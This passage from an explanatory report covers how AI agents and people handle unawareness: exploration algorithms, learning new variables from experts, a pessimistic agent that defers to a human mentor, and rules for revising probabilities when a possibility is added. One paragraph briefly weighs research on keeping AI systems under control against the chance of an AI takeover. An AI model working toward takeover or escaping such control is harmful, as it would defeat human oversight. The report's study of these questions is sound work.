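- If no attempt has more than a probability *c* of success, where *c* is below 1, the probability that every attempt fails is at least (1 − *c*) to the power S/*c*. If S stays finite, this never reaches zero.

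### How long the search takes

Their algorithm, URMAX, builds on the earlier RMAX, which treats any action it has not tried often enough in a state as if it yields the highest possible reward, and so tries everything. URMAX treats exploring the same way, but stops exploring in a state after a set number of failures. That number is the smallest for which the discovery probabilities add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable probability of ending up with a poor policy. URMAX can start with low guesses for the number of states, the number of actions and the highest reward, and raise them as it runs.

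With 10 states and δ at 5%, the probabilities must add up to about 6.7. If every attempt has a 5% chance of success, this takes 134 attempts in each state. If the chance on attempt *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), it takes about 1,220. In both cases, the running time grows only as a polynomial in quantities such as N and 1/δ. But if the sum after T attempts is only ln(ln T + 1), the agent needs about 10³⁴⁷ attempts. The sum still grows without limit, so the agent would eventually learn to act well, but the time required grows exponentially.

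These results assume that a missing action is never harder to find when more actions are missing. Halpern, Rong and Saxena show what can happen otherwise, using D(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*). If 900 actions were missing, the agent's first 100 attempts to find one would all fail with a probability of 90%, so it can't take 100 failures as a sign that little is missing. The agent could still learn to act well if it had an upper limit on the number of missing actions, but not otherwise.

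The designer also has to give URMAX the discovery probabilities. If the designer overestimates them, URMAX may stop searching too early. They are easiest to calculate when the designer can list everything the agent might try. For example, if the designer rounds off a helicopter's control settings, there are only finitely many to try, so testing them at random has a constant chance of success. The missing action is then one that the designer could describe but nobody has tested. The no-field system would discover phone calls through such a search only if the search included something that amounted to making one.

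### Learning new variables from an expert

An agent is unlikely to discover a concept such as "fungus" by random search. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018), a farming agent chooses seed and fertiliser for its barley and one year harvests a deformed crop. A neighbour explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent now has a new variable and a new action to fit into its model.

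As in Innes and Lascarides's coffee simulation, the expert volunteers advice only when the agent does badly enough. Each message introduces at most one new variable, because the number of possible causal models grows extremely fast with every variable added. The expert may say that pesticide would have been better than fertiliser "in those circumstances". The agent takes this to mean the circumstances it can observe, so two pieces of correct advice can seem to conflict.

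The agent asks a question in three situations:

| What the agent notices | What it asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of advice conflict | What was different about the two occasions? | The temperature was high |
| Two harvests match on everything it thinks it cares about, but bring different rewards | What else do I care about? | Bad publicity |
| It can't find anything that a variable affects | What does this variable affect? | The risk of weeds |

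The second question depends on rewards being consistent. A dosing system that receives a reward of 1 for a recovery and 0 for a failure would never have a reason to ask it, because the reward always matches the outcome. Only conflicting advice would lead such a system to ask about the missing supplement field.

### Fitting the new variable in

When the agent learns of a variable, it has to consider that the variable might influence any of the others. Suppose it is 80% sure that yield depends on soil and rain, and 20% sure that it depends on soil alone. It then hears about temperature. The agent keeps 90% of each probability where it was and moves 10% to a version that includes temperature:

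| Possible causes of yield | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soil and rain | 80% | 72% |
| Soil | 20% | 18% |
| Soil, rain and temperature | – | 8% |
| Soil and temperature | – | 2% |

This preserves the odds between the old hypotheses and favours simpler ones until the data support more complex ones. The agent never recorded the temperature of past harvests, so it throws away its old counts. It keeps the probabilities it learned from them but treats these as if they came from a small number of imaginary observations, so new harvests can soon outweigh them.

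Innes and colleagues tested the method on ten randomly generated problems with 21 yes-or-no variables each. The agent started aware of one action and one outcome, and learned from 3,000 pieces of evidence, each either a trial or a message from the expert. Rewards ranged from 0 to 50. The table gives the average reward the agent lost per decision, compared with the best possible policy, on the problems where it did best and worst.

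| Agent | Best problem | Worst problem |
|---|---|---|
| Never enlarges its model | 1.85 | 3.05 |
| Enlarges it, but forgets the probabilities it had learned | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Enlarges it and keeps them | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Aware of every variable from the start | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The agent made much better decisions by the end, but it earned only slightly more total reward than an agent that never enlarged its model (70,043 compared with 69,541 in the best problem). Each message from the expert used up a turn, so an expert who interrupted at almost every mistake helped the agent improve sooner but lowered its total reward to 48,726. An agent that started out aware of every variable took three to eight times as long to run.

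In the barley problem, the agent reached a nearly optimal policy without learning about weeds or infestation. It connected insects directly to yield instead. Innes and Lascarides later extended the approach to sequences of decisions. In a simulated factory with 774,144 combinations of state and action, their agent started with one variable and four actions. It approached the best policy faster than an agent that restarted its learning after every discovery.

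Innes and colleagues assume that the expert is infallible and that the agent can always observe a variable once told about it. A hospital could tell a dosing system about supplements, but someone would still have to add a field for them and fill it in before the system could observe them.

### Deferring to a mentor

A farming agent can afford a few bad harvests while it learns, but some mistakes are permanent. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst and can hand control to a mentor, such as a human whose behaviour is known to be safe. It works roughly as follows:

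1. The agent has a large set of models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability passes a threshold β.
3. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.
4. If the mentor seems likely to do better than that worst case, the agent hands over control and learns from what happens. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

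Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 60% to a model in which a new drug is excellent, 36% to one in which it is good, and 4% to one in which it is deadly. With β at 95%, the agent considers only the first two models and may prescribe the drug. With β at 99%, it also considers the third, so it will not prescribe the drug.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers never described that event. They also prove that in the long run the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

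The first result holds only if, for every model in the set, the set also includes a version that makes the same predictions until the unprecedented event occurs and predicts no reward afterwards. Past data can't distinguish the two models, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent takes the disastrous one seriously. How pessimistic the agent must be depends on the event, so β is difficult to choose for an event nobody has thought of.

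The set must also include the true model of the world, and for the second result the agent must be able to represent the mentor's behaviour. In this report's terms, then, the agent is uncertain, not unaware. Its "unknown unknowns" are dangers that the designers did not specify but that its models already cover. The no-field dosing system could not use the method to avoid giving the drug to someone who takes the supplement, because it cannot distinguish that event from an ordinary prescription. The agent is also an idealisation that would take far too much computing to run, and the method does not stop the mentor from causing a disaster.

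### Whether to suspend judgement

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that unawareness sometimes leaves an agent with no basis for choosing. His 2025 essay series is about people who want to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, however far in the future. His argument does not apply to a hospital choosing a drug, because the effects that matter there are much closer and easier to estimate.

DiGiovanni represents beliefs by a set of probability distributions. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Considerations that nobody has thought of may matter more than all the known ones, and there is little reason to favour any particular estimate of their effect. The known considerations are not a random sample, since people tend to notice what interests them. He concludes that the ranges of expected value are so wide that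 neither of two options is better, and that altruists should therefore suspend judgement about which does more good overall.

One of his examples is research on keeping AI systems under control. It might lower the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points, or raise it by one point if it made AI companies complacent. Its overall value also depends on how good the alternatives to a takeover would be. The research is beneficial under some plausible estimates and harmful under others.

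A common reply is that agents who settle on a best guess and act on it do better in practice. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an essay written entirely by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, tests this with simulations. In the first simulation, agents repeatedly chose either a safe option worth zero or one of ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful. They received noisy feedback on each project they tried. The table shows their average total value over 300 runs of 500 steps.

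| Agent | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Acts on precise probabilities | about 661 |
| Has ranges of probabilities and picks at random among options that nothing beats | about 670 |
| Has the same ranges, but takes the safe option unless a project is clearly better | 0 |

The agent that kept to the safe option never tried a project, so its ranges never narrowed. The agent that picked at random did as well as the one with precise probabilities, because it also learned from its choices. The benefit therefore came from trying projects rather than from having a best guess. In a second simulation, with a single decision and no feedback, acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

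In the essay's third model, an agent chooses between staying in a familiar area, which yields 1 per step, and entering an unfamiliar one. A single visit reveals whether the new area is good and yields 2 per step, or is bad, in which case the agent loses 50 and goes back. With 500 steps left, entering is better if the chance of a good area is above about 9%. An agent that can only place that chance between 15% and 90% should therefore enter, and it doesn't need to pick a number within that range. The essay concludes that a policy of exploring and then adapting can be clearly better than never exploring, even if single actions are impossible to compare.

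DiGiovanni replied to dan.pandori that he had never recommended doing nothing. He claims that considerations of overall good don't favour any option, including inaction, and that people may have other reasons to choose. He also argued that becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of all those that determine whether an action does good. Finally, nobody knows how many steps remain, which matters in the third model. With only 100 steps to go, entering is better only if the chance of a good area is above 34%, so an agent that puts this chance anywhere from 15% to 90% can't tell which option is better. The same is true if the number of steps could be anything from 100 to 500.

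The simulations also leave out unawareness. In the first, the agent knows about all ten projects and is uncertain only about their values. In the third, the agent knows the most it can lose and that it will learn everything it needs from one visit. The simulations give good reasons to explore when feedback is available, but these reasons do not help an agent that cannot put any limit on what it might find.

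dan.pandori answered that the remaining disagreement is about facts, namely how little people know about the long-term effects of their actions and how hard it is to learn more. In dan.pandori's view, poor short- and medium-term predictions would strengthen the case for suspending judgement, so good ones should weaken it. DiGiovanni's argument gives such successes less weight, because an action's effects over the next few years may say little about whether it does good in the very long run.

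## Revising beliefs after a new variable is added

When a hospital adds a supplement field to a dosing system's form, the system can describe states it could not describe before, and these need probabilities. The system also learned a 70% success rate without the field, and someone has to decide whether that figure still holds.

### Why conditioning cannot add a possibility

Bayesian agents normally learn by *conditioning*. When an agent learns that E is true, its new probability for any claim A is

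P(A and E) / P(E)

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* splits conditionalization into two parts. When an agent learns E, it becomes certain of E, and its probabilities conditional on E stay the same. The probability of every state that E rules out therefore drops to zero, and the probabilities of the remaining states grow in proportion. This rule can't assign a probability to a state that wasn't on the agent's original list, because it works by multiplying old probabilities and the new state has none.

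Conditioning cannot assign probability to a newly added possibility, because it never lowers a probability of one. If a system is certain that a patient has one of three diseases, it stays certain whatever the tests show, which leaves no probability for a fourth.

### Adding a possibility and splitting one

Steele and Stefánsson describe someone deciding whether to go to the cinema. This person expects the film to be in French or German and to be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Awareness can then grow in two ways:

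- *Expansion* adds possibilities. The person realises that the film could be a drama, which brings the total to six. The original four no longer cover everything.
- *Refinement* splits possibilities. The person realises that the language could be easy or hard to follow, so each of the four becomes two. The original four did cover everything, but coarsely.

Adding the supplement field is a refinement because it splits "works" and "fails" into finer states. De Canson counts every case as refinement, since a catch-all such as "some other genre" can also be split.

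In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) derive both kinds of state-space growth from one construction, in which a state specifies the outcome of every available action. Two drugs that can each work or fail give 2² = 4 states. If doctors discover a third outcome, such as a rash, there are 3² = 9 states, five of them new. If they discover a third drug instead, there are 2³ = 8 states, because each old state splits in two depending on whether the new drug works.

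### Keeping the ratios

Karni and Vierø's rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, keeps the ratios between old possibilities fixed. If P gives the probabilities before the discovery and P⁺ those after it, then for any old possibilities A and B with positive probability,

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose a hospital is investigating why the drug failed one patient. It gives 60% to skipped doses and 40% to faulty tablets, and assumes that only one explanation can be right. A pharmacist then suggests that a supplement blocked the drug. If the hospital gives this 20%, it divides the other 80% in the old ratio of three to two:

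| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped doses | 60% | 48% |
| Faulty tablets | 40% | 32% |
| Supplement | – | 20% |

If the hospital later rules out the supplement, conditioning returns the probabilities to 60% and 40%, which is why the rule is called "reverse" Bayesianism.

In a refinement, the probabilities of the finer states must add up to the probability of the old state they divide. The old possibilities still cover everything, so keeping the ratios between their probabilities fixed also keeps the probabilities themselves fixed. The philosopher Richard Bradley defends this for beliefs in general. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) reports his argument that finding a description too coarse gives no reason to change one's mind about the coarse claims themselves.

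Karni and Vierø base the rule on the assumption that a discovery should not change which of two options an agent prefers if the options differ only when one of the old possibilities is true. Before the pharmacist speaks, the hospital would be indifferent between winning $20 if the patient skipped doses and $30 if the tablets were faulty. If it is still indifferent afterwards, the ratio of the two probabilities must still be three to two.

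Statisticians have a similar rule for adding a new model to a list, which *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes using Dennis Lindley's term "extending the conversation". The new model changes the overall probability of the data, but not the relative probabilities of any two existing models.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets. The pharmacist's suggestion could have received 2% or 90%. *The Geometry of Knowing* (2026) proves that infinitely many distributions over a longer list are compatible with the old one. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not supply the prior either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the options.

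### Adding the supplement field

For the no-field system, reverse Bayesianism requires the "works" states to add up to 70% and the "fails" states to 30%. Both of these distributions qualify:

| State | Correct distribution | Supplement treated as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| No supplement, works | 60% | 46.7% |
| No supplement, fails | 6.7% | 20% |
| Supplement, works | 10% | 23.3% |
| Supplement, fails | 23.3% | 10% |

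The first distribution assigns the two groups of patients their true success rates of 90% and 30%. The second assigns both groups 70%, so the system still has no reason to phone anyone, even though it now has a supplement field. Only records with the field filled in can show which distribution is right.

Even the 70% total may have to change. Suppose the hospital already had a report that two-thirds of its patients now take the supplement, but the system could not use it. Once the system has the field and the two success rates, it should lower its overall estimate to 50%. The ratio of "works" to "fails" drops from 7:3 to 1:1, which breaks the rule.

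### When a new possibility bears on the old ones

Steele and Stefánsson's case against the rule has this form:

1. Reverse Bayesianism fixes the ratio between two old possibilities whenever awareness grows.
2. A new possibility can bear on which of two old ones is more likely.
3. A rational agent takes this into account, so the ratio changes.
4. Reverse Bayesianism is therefore not a general requirement of rationality.

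In one example offered to support the second premise, the cinemagoer thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded. On realising that a film's language could be easy or hard, the cinemagoer therefore expects it to be easy, and associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose the cinemagoer had thought thrillers and comedies equally likely, now gives easy language a probability of 80%, and believes thrillers make up 70% of the easy films and 30% of the hard ones. The probability of a thriller then rises from 50% to 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%.

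In another example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late, and he suspects an affair. Another friend then points out that the two may be planning a surprise party for him. Suppose he had assigned 80% probability to an affair and 20% to friendship, and now assigns 50% to a party. The remaining 50% might divide into 40% for an affair and 10% for friendship without a party. Friendship would then have 60% in total, and the ratio of affair to friendship would have changed from 4:1 to 2:3.

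One reply is that "they are just friends" becomes a different claim once a party is added to the possibilities, so the rule does not apply to it. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc. Mahtani adds that if every discovery replaced all the old claims, there would be none left to apply the rule to.

Defenders could also say that the cinemagoer, knowing what the owner is like, should have expected a thriller all along. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the cinemagoer could not have concluded this without considering how difficult the film's language would be.

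A third reply separates two steps. First awareness grows while all ratios stay fixed, and then ordinary learning changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, because the cinemagoer learns no new fact. This objection is weaker in the drug example, where the sales report is evidence that the system could not use until it had the field. An engineer would naturally add the field first and then enter the report. Roussos (2024) also separates two stages in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, and argues that we need a theory of how the set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for the probabilities.

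The rule is easier to defend in a narrower range of settings. Steele and Stefánsson accept that it may hold in settings like Karni and Vierø's, where the states are mutually exclusive and each is a complete description. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the rule so that a discovery can also eliminate old states.

Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker rule, *awareness rigidity*, under which the old probabilities still hold if we assume that one of the old possibilities is true. The party example satisfies this rule, since without a party the odds of an affair are still 4:1. But in a refinement the old possibilities cover everything, so the rule again requires every old probability to stay the same, and the cinema example violates it. They leave open whether the rule holds for expansion.

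### Two cases with the same numbers

Mahtani describes a guest at a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and assigns a 50% probability to the singer being the landlord and 50% to it being Bob. Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, so the guest also assigns 50% to "a tenant is singing". Then the guest realizes there may be another tenant.

If every old ratio stays fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely. But "a tenant" now covers both Bob and the other tenant, so the other tenant gets zero probability. Applying the rule only to claims that exclude each other gives the same result. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every possibility, so both stay at 50%. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so their ratio keeps Bob at 50% too, which again leaves zero for the other tenant.

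Steele and Stefánsson have proposed a restriction that works here. Let N be the claim that one of the new possibilities is true. The ratio of A to B stays fixed only if N rules out both A and B, or if

P⁺(A given N) / P⁺(B given N) = P(A) / P(B)

If another tenant is singing, neither the landlord nor Bob is, so the landlord and Bob must remain equally likely to be the singer. However, it can become more likely that a tenant is singing than that the landlord is.

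Mahtani's other example uses a fair ten-pence coin. Someone gives heads and tails 50% each and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They then learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge rules out both heads and a lion, so the restricted rule keeps heads and the lion equally likely. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 50%. If the new possibility gets 20% in each example, sensible probabilities would be:

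| Example | Landlord or heads | Bob or lion | Other tenant or Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the discovery | 50% | 50% | – |
| Singer, after | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Coin, after | 50% | 30% | 20% |

The coin example also violates awareness rigidity. The chance of heads, given that the coin shows heads or a lion, is now 50/80, or 62.5%.

The two examples have the same starting probabilities and the same logical structure, so Mahtani doubts that any formal restriction could give the right result in both. She suggests that people have attitudes toward possibilities they are not conscious of. A first-time visitor would be only mildly surprised by another tenant, while an old friend of Bob's would be astonished. Her suggestion could also apply to a language model that has information about supplements but has not mentioned them, though not to the no-field system, which has no attitude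 toward supplements.

How the old probabilities were assigned also explains the difference. The 50% for heads is based on the coin's fairness, which has nothing to do with engravings. The guest assigned the landlord 50% by dividing the probability evenly between the only two people who came to mind, so that number is no longer justified when there is a third.

### Fresh priors, reserves and ranges

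Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* describes someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics and assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. They then learn that there are two kinds of liberal and reasonably assign one quarter to each of the four positions, which raises the probability that Jan is liberal from one third to one half. The change would make less sense if the original thirds had come from a survey.

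Pettigrew examined six standard arguments for conditioning and found that they lead to different conclusions about awareness growth. Two compare plans for learning by their expected results, which an agent can't calculate for discoveries it has not thought of. Two more require only that the agent's current probabilities be an average of those it might adopt later, which allows almost any response. The last two imply that the agent should keep its old probabilities in a refinement, but don't determine how it should respond to an expansion. They also assume that the agent still trusts its old probabilities, and a discovery can undermine that trust.

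Pettigrew suggests asking what probabilities one would have started with had one known about the new possibility, and then updating those on all the evidence so far. Most beliefs would stay the same. For example, learning of a new political position gives no reason to reconsider how many white rhinos are left.

The dosing system's old records limit the new probabilities but do not fully determine them. If one in three of the recorded patients took the supplement, and the drug works for *a*% of patients without it and *b*% of those with it, then 2*a* + *b* = 210. So *a* is between 55 and 100, and *b* is between 10 and 100. If new records show that *a* is 90, the hospital can work out that *b* is 30 without giving the drug to any more supplement takers.

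Until then, the system could use the whole range. Vierø (2021), in *An intertemporal model of growing awareness*, mentions a model by Grant, Meneghel and Tourky in which beliefs become imprecise after awareness expands and grow precise again with experience. In the drug example, the alternative's 60% lies inside both ranges, so the system cannot yet tell which drug is better for either group.

Another approach reserves some probability for discoveries in advance, as Karni and Vierø do with "none of the above". *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) illustrates this with an urn. An agent gives 50% to drawing a red ball, 25% to a blue one and 25% to a new colour. After a green ball appears, the agent could give green 6.25%, leave 18.75% for colours still unseen, and keep red and blue unchanged. Like any catch-all, this reserve helps with an expansion but not with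 the supplement field.

Schipper also shows that slight doubt about the old probabilities can lead an agent to violate the ratio rule. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that two possibilities are equally likely and 10% confident that one is twice as likely as the other, and always acts on the single view it trusts most. A new variable might split the favoured view into ten detailed versions with 9% each, while the rival view has one version with 10%. The agent then switches to the rival view, and its ratio changes from 1:1 to 2:1. An agent that averaged over the views would keep its old ratio.

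Steele and Stefánsson conclude that there is no general rule for changing one's beliefs as little as possible. A new variable redescribes every old possibility, so they see no clear boundary between the beliefs it affects and those it leaves alone. Judging by the rhino example, redescription alone seems a weak reason for their conclusion. Mahtani's pair of examples is stronger evidence, because any rule that uses only the old probabilities and their logical relations would have to treat the singer and the coin alike. Agents may face tighter limits when they predict future discoveries. In a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefánsson argued that rationality strictly constrains how people can expect themselves to respond to such discoveries.

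### Which estimates a retrained system can keep

The success rate that a system learned without the supplement field averages over patients who take the supplement and patients who do not. It stays correct as an average while their shares stay the same, but it is wrong for individual patients if the two groups have different rates. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the older patients take the supplement and one in six of the younger ones:

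| Old estimate | After adding the field |
|---|---|
| The drug works for 70% of patients overall | Keep as an average while one in three takes the supplement |
| The drug has a 70% chance of working for this patient | Estimate again (90% or 30%) |
| The alternative works for 60% of patients overall | Keep as an average, but check each group separately |
| The drug works for 60% of older patients and 80% of younger ones | Estimate again |
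| Half of the patients are older | Keep |

The age estimates need the most care. Age appeared to matter only because older patients take the supplement more often. Among patients who do not take the supplement, the drug works for 90% of patients in each age group.

Engineers who keep the old estimates and train only a correction for the supplement would preserve this mistake. The best fixed corrections add 17.5 percentage points for patients who don't take the supplement and subtract 35 for those who do. The system would then predict 77.5% for older patients without the supplement and 97.5% for younger ones, when the true figure for both is 90%. The engineers have to estimate the effects of age and the supplement together to fix the mistake.

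They also have to mark the supplement entry in old records as unknown. Suppose the software fills in "no" for 10,000 past patients, 7,000 of whom improved. If the hospital then treats 200 patients who really do not take the supplement and 180 of them improve, the system's estimate for "no supplement" will be 7,180 out of 10,200, or about 70%.

A new prompt can introduce a variable to a language model without providing any data about it. If the model has only a trial's overall success rate of 70%, a mention of supplements does not provide the rates for patients who take them and patients who don't. The model should request those rates or treat the 70% as an average that may not apply to a particular patient.

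Prompts can also add possibilities. For example, a user might suggest a fourth disease to a model that was considering three. The model can keep the ratios between the probabilities of the original three as long as the patient can have only one of the diseases and the suggestion does not change how well each of the three explains the symptoms. Some agents add possibilities themselves. *BALAR* (2026) describes an agent that questions a user and can add states to its list when its beliefs remain too uncertain.

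Someone who mentions a new possibility may have a motive for doing so. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies a buyer who learns from a supplier that the supplier's costs could be higher than she had imagined. The supplier may have said this to get a better price, so the buyer considers why the supplier spoke, rules out any costs she can on that basis, and keeps her old probability ratios only among the costs that remain. A model that is told about a supplement's dangers by the maker of a rival product should likewise consider the motive before it changes its estimates.
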